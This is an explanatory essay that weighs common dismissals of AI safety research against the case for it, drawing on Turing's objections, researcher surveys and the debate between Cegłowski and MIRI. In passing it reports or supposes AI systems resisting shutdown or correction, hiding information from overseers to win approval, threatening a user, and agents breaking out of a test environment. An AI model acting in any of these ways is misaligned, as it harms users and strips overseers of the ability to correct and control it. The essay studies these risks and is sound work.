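# Common dismissals of AI safety as a research problem, and how they hold up

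## What AI safety research claims, and what a dismissal has to show

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them from causing serious harm. Universities, AI companies and non-profit institutes employ people to do it. Its topics include the shutdown problem (how to build a capable system that people can still switch off), reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing the task) and robustness under conditions unlike those of training. All three are search terms in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study that sorted papers into safety and ethics.

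A dismissal is an argument that AI safety is not a real problem, or that nobody can usefully work on it. The same few reasons recur: the danger is science fiction, it is too early to work on it, machines have no will, ordinary engineering will handle it, machines understand nothing, science must first explain consciousness or quantum physics, or the problem has no solution.

### The core claim

The case for doing the research has four steps.

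1. Capable AI systems pursue objectives.
2. People find it hard to specify those objectives exactly, or to train them into a system exactly.
3. A capable system that pursues a wrong objective can do serious harm.
4. Researchers can work now on methods to prevent this.

Capability means what a system can get done, regardless of what goes on inside it. A pocket calculator, for example, is extremely capable at arithmetic. Pursuing an objective, in this usage, doesn't require desire either. A navigation app picks the route with the shortest travel time, and when a road closes it picks another. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argues that safety depends on what a system can achieve and how well it solves problems, even if it processes information quite differently from a person.

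A misspecified objective is a goal that, as written or trained, leaves out something people care about. For example, a call centre that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get short calls and unsolved problems. Bengio describes how the same thing can happen with an AI system whose developers have added safety rules. The rules are always approximate, because nobody can write down completely what is unacceptable. If the system can easily reach its main goal while respecting every interpretation of the rules, all goes well. If it is hard to do both, the system has to search for a way, and is likely to find readings that follow the letter of the rules but miss their point, much as a company's lawyers do with a statute. Present methods add a complication, because engineers design how a system learns rather than directly designing its behaviour, and what it has learned is complex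 and hard to inspect.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers or users want. A taxi driver paid by the meter, for example, is slightly misaligned with a passenger in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. Its example is an early version of a leading chatbot that produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user. No one intended that output, so it is decent evidence that developers do not fully control what they build. It is much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, and the report treats it as unclear whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

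Harm can follow because a system is very good at the wrong thing. It can also follow from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any other goal. For example, someone who wants to travel and someone who wants to start a choir may both begin by saving money. For AI systems, the instrumental goals usually proposed are staying switched on and gaining resources. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that a system that no longer exists cannot achieve its objective, so continued operation is useful for almost any objective. Keeping the objective unchanged is useful for the same reason. A system may therefore resist people who notice a mistake and try to correct it, even without malice or a fear of death. But this argument is about what would be useful to a system, and only experiments can settle how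 far actual systems behave that way.

Researchers call the gravest outcome of this kind loss of control, but not all define it the same way. The international report's definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a lower threshold, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A critic could find the international report's scenario far-fetched and still take the European one seriously.

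Many writers extend the argument to human extinction, which requires more premises. One usually involves artificial general intelligence, or AGI. This is an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, so the same system could keep a firm's accounts, translate its contracts and plan its research. Definitions vary in how much they require. Swoboda and colleagues require good performance across a wide range of tasks, similar to that of humans. Bengio requires a system to be at least as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical actions, a standard no living person meets. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Chess programs already have that advantage over the best human players, but only in chess.

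In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the extinction argument, an AGI repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it becomes a superintelligence that can anticipate any attempt to stop it. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced this idea, called the intelligence explosion, in the 1960s. Refuting it would seriously weaken the extinction argument, but the four-step claim does not rely on an intelligence explosion.

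AI safety researchers claim that work done now can help, but they do not promise that it will succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains unclear whether existing research directions will suffice as systems become more capable. Bengio writes that nobody currently knows how to make an AGI behave as its developers intend. He also chairs the international report, so these are not two independent judgements. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of published scenarios, includes one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She argued in 2022 that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would likely lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. Safety research is meant to find such countermeasures.

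### Two tests for a dismissal

To succeed, a dismissal has to show that one of the four steps is wrong. Someone who says that machines have no will denies that they pursue objectives in any sense that matters. Someone who trusts ordinary engineering can accept that objectives go wrong and deny only that fixing them requires a special field of research. Those who say that it is too early, or that mathematics rules out a solution, may not dispute the danger, but they deny that work on it can be useful now or, in the second case, ever.

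People can disagree about the size of the risk without dismissing the research. One researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at one in five and another at one in a thousand, and they might still fund the same laboratory. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, distinguish denialists, who reject the idea that the dangers exist, from skeptics, who accept that AI can do harm but doubt the extent. Yampolskiy (2021), in an earlier survey with the same title, also describes the "AI safety skeptic", who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can build safe AI. Such a skeptic may fear AI more than anyone else in the debate, but an argument that concludes research is pointless is still a dismissal.

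Any dismissal faces two questions. Is the premise true, and does the conclusion follow from it? It pays to ask them separately, because an obviously true premise can carry a bad conclusion a long way. Take an invented argument:

*Lifts have no feelings. Therefore nobody needs to inspect their brakes.*

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that only things with feelings can hurt people, which is false. Philosophers call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The lift argument is not valid as it stands, and adding the missing premise would make it valid but still not sound.

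An argument that fails a test should be rejected, but its conclusion may still be true. The lift may be permanently out of service, for example, and so need no inspection. Similarly, refuting every dismissal of AI safety would not show that AI is dangerous, because the four steps would still need their own support.

Several dismissals depend on a word from philosophy or mathematics, and the second test is then often whether the word keeps one meaning throughout. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as how a toothache feels. Understanding has two senses. In the behavioural sense, it means using information correctly in new situations, as a cook does when adapting a recipe because the eggs have run out. In the inner sense, it means grasping meaning from within, as when a joke in a foreign language suddenly makes sense. A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single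 procedure can answer it correctly for every program. The standard example is whether a program will ever finish. This is easy to answer for many particular programs, but no procedure can get all of them right.

### Turing's list

*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces worry about these risks to two novelists, Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. The standard objections are almost as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1950) proposed to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers to questions. He then went through nine objections he expected. Modern dismissals of AI safety include versions of four of them.

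The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought it too slight to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He added that people seldom state it so openly, and that it is likely to be strong among intellectuals because they value the power of thinking more than others do.

Turing illustrated the argument from consciousness by quoting a 1949 lecture by Professor Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, on a strict reading, this means the only way to know whether a machine thinks is to be that machine, and the only way to know whether another person thinks is to be that person. He pointed out that, in practice, examiners use an oral examination to find out whether a candidate understands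 something or has "learnt it parrot fashion", which tests understanding through behaviour. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but did not think anyone had to clear up the mystery before answering his question.

The mathematical objection starts from proofs by Kurt Gödel, Turing himself and others that any given machine of a certain type will fail on some questions, however long it has to reply. One such question is whether another machine, described in full, will ever answer "yes" to anything. Some people took this to prove that machines have a limitation the human intellect does not. Turing replied that they had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person might outdo one particular machine, but never all machines at once.

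Lady Lovelace's objection comes from her 1842 memoir on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the Engine has no pretensions to originate anything and can do only what people know how to order it to do. One variant of the objection is that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had not worked out what to expect of them. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. His reply matters for safety because someone who writes an instruction without seeing everything that follows from it may get an outcome nobody wanted, even though the machine did exactly as instructed.

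The remaining five objections are that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, that machines will never do some particular thing (Turing's examples include telling right from wrong and enjoying strawberries and cream), that the nervous system is continuous while digital machines are not, that human behaviour follows no fixed rules, and that people may have extrasensory perception. All nine are objections to the possibility of thinking machines, and none is an argument that such machines would be safe.

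The following year he came to the question of who would be in charge. Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May, said that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. In another piece from the same period, which appeared only after his death, he went further and wrote that one should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. (In the novel, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out, they never do.)

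### The modern catalogues

Several authors have since collected the objections to worrying about AI, much as Turing collected those to thinking machines. Yampolskiy sorts his collection by topic, under six headings: priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. His technical objections include both "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off", although the first denies that the dangerous machine will ever exist and the second supposes that it does and offers a remedy. Yampolskiy also quotes a scheme by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that separates the two. Russell sorts objections by whether they deny the problem, admit it but argue against any attempt to solve it, or propose an instant solution.

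Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort dismissals by the "type of mistaken thinking involved". One heading, "Crux of Time Illusion", covers the view that the danger is too far off to matter. Others cover uncertainty, competing priorities and claims of impossibility. Readers therefore see a dismissal labelled as a mistake before they read the argument for it.

Bengio addresses thirteen groups, from those who think AGI is impossible to those who see concern about it as a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake overrides any probability, however small. Quite a few of his headings concern policy, such as treaties, open-source releases and rivalry with China, and have little to do with whether there is a research problem. His general answer is that with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. That is reasonable if the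 basic case for danger is at least plausible, but it does not show that any particular objection has a false premise.

Swoboda and colleagues come closest to applying the two tests. They take the three arguments they consider most popular, write each out as numbered premises and a conclusion, and check both validity and soundness. One is the Distraction Argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI does today. Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't show whether the risk is real. They acknowledge that the arguments are reconstructions and that actual critics may not hold them in that form.

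They also say that critics of AI risk get plenty of space in the press, but hardly any scholarly publications set out their position rigorously. Most catalogues of the objections were written by people who reject them. Bengio is open about which side he is on. Yampolskiy ends his survey with ways to make skepticism less common, answers most objections in a few lines, and lists eight more only by nickname because he finds them too weak to describe. The catalogues are useful for finding out which objections exist, but a reader can better judge how strong an objection is by reading the people who made it.

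Yampolskiy defends the field by citing a broad consensus "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it", and offers as evidence open letters signed by thousands of practitioners. When critics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he says that this misrepresents what researchers think, and that it would be irrelevant even if true, because truth isn't decided by vote. If that is right, his open letters are irrelevant too. What AI researchers believe is a factual question, and people have asked them.

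## What AI researchers say when they are asked

There are two ways to find out which dismissals AI researchers agree with. An interviewer can explain the case for AI safety and listen to the objections, or a surveyor can list objections and count how many people agree with each. Surveys are better for measuring how common an objection is, but interviews can bring up objections that nobody thought to list.

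### Gates's interviews, 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data) in February and March 2022. ChatGPT came out later that year, so the results are best read as a record of what researchers thought before its release. Gates picked 92 of the interviewees at random from researchers with papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. The group was young, with a median age of about 30, and included 38 PhD students but only three full professors.

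Gates put two arguments to the researchers, using an imaginary AI chief executive as the example. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The owners might tell the AI executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, but nobody knows how to translate all of that into mathematics. The second, the argument from instrumental goals, was that such a system has a reason to stop people from shutting it down or limiting it. For example, if people must approve the AI executive's plans from a one-page memo, it can improve its chances of approval by leaving things out.

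Of the 97, 55 called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid. They used "valid" in the everyday sense of a good argument, not the logician's sense. These counts are generous because they include anyone who called the argument valid at any point in the conversation. The published figures imply that at least 18 people called the first argument valid at one point and invalid at another, so at most 37 accepted it without ever rejecting it. At least 15 people called the second argument both valid and invalid.

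Interviewees often rejected the first argument because they thought the normal course of AI development would solve such problems, although this category combined rather different answers. Other interviewees said that developers would test systems and catch the faults before release, or that nobody would design the objective in a way that caused trouble. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common answers to the second argument were that nobody would design the objective that way and that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. Most of these answers are predictions about what engineers will do.

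People who accepted an argument were not much more willing to work on alignment than those who rejected it. Gates asked some of the interviewees, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment. Among the 50 who answered and had also judged the first argument, 68% of those who called it valid said no, as did 69% of those who rejected it. Those who said no explained that they had other skills and priorities, or that they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems. The comparison is rough because Gates tended to skip this question with people who had rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration. Still, it suggests that many researchers stayed out of the field for reasons that had little to do with dismissing the arguments.

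About five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to do something new in their work. The answers don't show in which direction those beliefs changed. None of the 13 people who had shown some interest in alignment research during the interviews reported doing anything new.

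The counts show that these researchers were split, but they aren't reliable enough to show that a narrow majority agreed. According to the announcement of the results, *"AI Risk Discussions" website*, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed analysed them. Huang could see who had given each answer, and nobody systematically double-checked the labels. Gates also asked or avoided some questions depending on how interested the person seemed.

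### Field's survey, 2025

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to count how many researchers hold particular objections. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship he belonged to. In total, 111 people responded.

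Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. This high standard makes it easier to agree that AGI is "too far away".

| Statement, slightly shortened | Share who agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
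| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
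| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Three of these statements are premises of well-known dismissals: that AGI is too far away, that AIs will have no goals, and that people can always switch them off. A large minority of respondents agreed with each. The rest did not necessarily disagree, since they could also choose the neutral middle of the scale. The average response to "too far away" across all respondents was 2.98, almost exactly neutral. Agreeing with the statement that risks are overstated is not a dismissal, because that statement is about the size of the danger.

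Among respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements, since the two figures add up to 119%. These views can be consistent, because an AI system that controls a power grid could cause a catastrophe even if it could do nothing else.

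The gap between safety researchers and everyone else depends on very few people's answers, though it looks large, particularly on the off switch. Every average in the safety researchers' column is a whole number of sevenths, as it would be if only seven people had answered. The response rate was also low, and Field warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply, which would make the dismissals look rarer than they are.

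Field's list also comes from Gates's interviews. He used Claude, a large language model, to extract the objections from 42 of them, and rewrote the top nine as statements for people to rate. An objection that appears in both studies was therefore not found independently in each.

Field did not ask whether ordinary development will solve alignment or whether testing will catch the faults, although both were common reasons in Gates's interviews. His list also left out the claims that the danger is science fiction, that machines understand nothing and that the problem has no solution.

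The view that science must explain consciousness before anyone can work on safety is not among the nine statements, and it was not a common reason for rejecting Gates's two arguments either. One respondent did mention consciousness when Field asked an open question about the top misconception concerning catastrophic risk, answering that AGI "will develop their own consciousness and try to eliminate humans like many movies". But this respondent apparently thought that worried people expect machines to become conscious, which is a different view. Field's figures therefore don't show how many researchers think safety work must wait for an explanation of consciousness.

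### Tools and agents

Field found that people who thought future AIs will be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off. He calls this the "AI as controllable tool" perspective. Other respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, which he calls the "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspective. Respondents who wanted AGI built soon also agreed more strongly that a misbehaving AI can always be turned off. They rated that statement 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI built rated it 1.8.

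It makes sense that these beliefs go together. If a machine has no goals, it has no reason to resist being switched off, and a machine that never resists is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who gives up the first belief has less reason to keep the other two. But correlated answers do not show that researchers fall into two separate groups. Tall people tend to have larger feet, yet most people are close to average in both height and foot size.

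### Unfamiliarity and doubt

Field also asked how well people knew several terms from AI safety. For instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with different objectives will share instrumental goals, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors.

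The more striking number in the abstract of Field's paper, that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, is a mistake. In the results, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Field combined two other answers, one of which was "heard of it", to get the 63%. The remaining 16% must have known a little about the idea. So 37% had heard of it, plus an unknown part of the 63%.

The people who knew these ideas least were also the least concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. These percentages come from small numbers of people. About a quarter of the sample knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation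 between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. This familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared).

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. That is possible, but a correlation cannot establish it. Perhaps people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it than people who think the worry is silly. The sample also includes safety researchers, whom Field recruited deliberately and who tend to be both familiar with the terms and concerned. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a critic could use the same reasoning to conclude that worry comes from not knowing how the systems work.

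Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better way to find out whether knowledge changes minds. He randomly assigned each person a short text to read and then asked about the nine statements again. Three of the texts were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text. The reading took less than five minutes, and a longer course might have had more effect. The experiment does not support the idea that doubters would change their minds if they were better informed.

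Gates's interviews do not fit that idea very well either. Of the 55 people who called the first argument valid, 30 had never heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of it were only a bit more likely to accept the argument. It seems many researchers can be persuaded within minutes of first hearing about the problem, while others who know the field remain unconvinced.

### The AI Impacts surveys

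Many more people have answered surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says its questions were nearly identical to those in the earlier two surveys, which makes it easier to see how opinion has changed.

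Researchers filled in the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the survey in detail. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses (about 10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

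In this survey, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, or much more. In 2016, only 47% had said that safety should have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cites that earlier figure and reports on a separate survey of machine learning researchers, in which 68% wanted safety to have a higher priority. That survey described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could want all of this without thinking that a misaligned system might ever escape control, but someone who wants more safety research is unlikely to think there is nothing to research.

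On alignment, opinion was closer to an even split. In the latest survey, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI with wrongly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Respondents could be less concerned than that and still think someone should do the research, just as people insure their houses without being extremely concerned about fire.

AI Impacts also asked about the chance that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The exact wording seems to matter little. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three of four differently worded questions about such outcomes in 2023 had a median answer of 5%, and the fourth had a median of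 10%. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a frequency. But the answers are evidence that researchers believe the danger is not negligible.

Many AI researchers wanted more safety research without believing in an intelligence explosion. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 only 29% of respondents thought the argument for one was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, while 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Much more than 29% already wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

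The surveys are best known for their forecasts of when there will be high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* states that the forecasts assume science continues without major disruption. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest edition. Over eight years, the wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years to 18.

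AI Impacts also asked when machines will be able to take over every occupation, and the 50% date was 2098. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, it is hard to see which occupation they would still be unable to take over for another 56 years. AI Impacts does not know exactly why the two answers differ so much, so 2042 is not a reliable date to plan around. The dates are poor evidence of when such machines will arrive, but better evidence that researchers expect them sooner than they used to. The date for all occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 one.

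Fewer researchers may now deny that AGI is possible as well. In Gates's interviews, 22% said that humanity would never build it, most often because they did not see progress at the time leading to it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 3.9% said that AGI cannot be built and 22.3% said that it already exists. The poll was small and used its own definition of AGI, so only the broad direction deserves much weight.

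Newer interviews cover more specific dangers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) spoke to 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some observers who used to be more skeptical have partly changed their minds, but many premises of the case for extreme risk remain hotly contested.

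Even researchers who take these risks seriously often worry more about something else. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information, such as faked videos, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with the 46% who thought so about powerful AI with wrongly set goals. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Someone can think a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and still worry most days about fake news. But these results help explain why some researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction.

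## It is science fiction and a distraction: Maciej Cegłowski's talk of 2016

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction often add that the danger itself is science fiction. Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, made both charges in a talk at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016. He published the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". It still circulates, and the website Boing Boing recommended it in June 2026 in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

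Calling a danger science fiction doesn't show that it can't happen. Jules Verne sent people to the Moon in a novel about a century before astronauts went there. Cegłowski's case doesn't depend on the label. He calls the computer that takes over the world a staple of science fiction, but adds that enough people believe in it that it deserves an answer. He is responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in a book also called *Superintelligence* that an intelligence explosion is likely and dangerous.

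Cegłowski answers in two ways, which he calls the inside view and the outside view. Suppose people in funny robes come to your door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. On the inside view, you examine their reasons. On the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they all speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult, even if you can't refute their arguments.

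The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, published a point-by-point reply in 2017, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI counts eleven arguments of each kind. It has a stake in the dispute, but it credits Cegłowski with setting out Bostrom's case well.

### His arguments about AI

Cegłowski opens with a story from 1945. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski calls this a legitimate concern, and the episode is a good example of safety research, since the physicists investigated a far-fetched catastrophe before running the experiment. He thinks they could trust their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas people today understand minds about as well as alchemists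 understood chemistry. But if the calculation is harder for AI, that is a reason to put more work into it.

Several of his arguments are jokes with a serious point. Stephen Hawking, he says, could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. A very intelligent AI system on a server might be just as unable to make people do what it wants. MIRI replies that people are easier to influence than cats because they respond to words and money. A system with an internet connection can send emails, trade shares and hire someone to catch the cat. MIRI has the stronger argument, because an AI system can communicate with people in ways that Hawking could not with a cat.

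Cegłowski also argues that an AI system might be unambitious, like a former roommate of his, the smartest person he ever met, who mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. MIRI accepts that people don't pursue one goal without limit, and that designers may be able to build systems that don't either. However, someone has to work out how to specify a limited task, and companies may earn more from systems that do more. The example is therefore a better reason to research how to limit AI systems' tasks than to dismiss the field.

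Cegłowski also doubts that an AI system would have a simple goal. He suggests that a machine devoted to making paper clips, the favourite example of Bostrom's supporters, might write poems about paper clips instead of turning people into them. But complicated goals need not be kind, and MIRI points out that a company can have a complicated organisation and still aim only to maximise its value.

Many of the other arguments are about how fast a system could improve itself. Cegłowski notes that children need years to become intelligent, and expects an AI system to need a long upbringing too. MIRI replies that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has 100,000 consultations, about as many as Britain's National Health Service has every 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's data would therefore have the equivalent of roughly 50,000 years of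 experience. This shows that a machine could get through the material quickly, but not that it would learn as much from each case as a doctor does.

Cegłowski also argues that nobody can become a great surgeon by operating on the surgical part of their own brain. MIRI replies that software is different, since a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart. In 2016, Cegłowski could fairly say that progress came from training simple networks on large amounts of data, with no obvious part for a system to improve. That is less true now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's own claim that its Claude models write most of the code merged into its codebase. People still direct that work, so it is far from the weekend of runaway improvement that Cegłowski makes fun of. But even if he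 is right that this will never happen, he has refuted only the intelligence explosion, which the basic case for safety research does not need.

Under the heading "Slavic Pessimism", Cegłowski says that people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of building a perfectly safe superintelligence at the first attempt. If that is true, it is a reason to worry about building one, which means the argument supports the other side. MIRI agrees that nobody should rely on getting everything right the first time, and lists research meant to make that unnecessary, such as work on systems that accept correction and systems that have little effect on anything outside their task.

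Cegłowski's most serious objection to the research is that AI risk is like string theory, "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". MIRI grants that this is a huge problem. In 2016, no systems existed on which to test most of these ideas. By 2026, developers could watch AI agents break out of a test environment, so the objection now applies mainly to claims about systems much more capable than existing ones.

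### His arguments about the believers

The rest of the talk is about how believing in superintelligence affects people. Cegłowski thinks it makes them grandiose, because they multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives until no other problem seems worth working on. He thinks it also flatters them, because in their story a few clever programmers save the universe. He calls it a religion for people who don't believe in God, with an all-powerful being, an urgent deadline, a need for money and four routes to immortality. He also accuses Silicon Valley's believers of copying the machine they fear by seeking power and manipulating people. His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs OpenAI.

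Some of this may fairly describe people in the technology industry, but as an argument about AI it fails the second test, because vain people can be right. MIRI observes that nobody would set the nuclear security budget by how much they liked the physicist Leó Szilárd's temperament. It also points out that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that we have to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart.

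The outside view has a better version, however. MIRI states part of it more clearly than Cegłowski does: people have predicted the imminent transformation of the world many times, and most of them have been wrong. Cegłowski adds, drawing on the blogger Scott Alexander, that finding an argument convincing is hardly a reason to believe it if bad arguments convince you too. As a young man, Alexander read several alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, even though they contradicted each other. He concluded that he couldn't trust his own judgement on such matters.

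Some invented numbers show how strong this point is. Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 predictions of doom are correct. A listener who is easily persuaded believes 9 of the 10 correct ones, but also half of the 990 wrong ones, which is 495. Of the 504 predictions this listener believes, fewer than 2% are correct. Hearing a convincing argument has barely raised the probability that the prediction is correct from the initial 1%. A listener who is short of time and knows little about AI may reasonably ignore the argument and judge by appearances.

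Now suppose that an expert also believes 9 of the 10 correct predictions, but only 1 in 100 of the wrong ones. The expert believes about 19 predictions, and almost half of them are correct. The better people are at checking arguments, the less they need to rely on appearances such as robes. MIRI makes this point in its main reply. It accepts that surface appearances are useful evidence, "but only to a point", and argues that they lose most of their value as evidence once someone has examined the reasons. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because earlier would-be fliers had crashed would have lost money, and examining the engineering would have helped them judge the odds.

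MIRI also proposes that a good objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. A clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, but only the second clown's claim implies that 0 = 1.

This reply works for anyone who can judge the arguments or ask someone who can. It doesn't help Alexander's gullible reader, who can't tell whether MIRI's reasons are better than the cranks'. But the decision about whether AI safety is a research problem falls to universities and funding agencies, which can pay people to check the arguments.

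The history of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Warnings of smaller disasters do come true. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) describes how engineers warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch, and the shuttle exploded the next day, killing all seven people on board.

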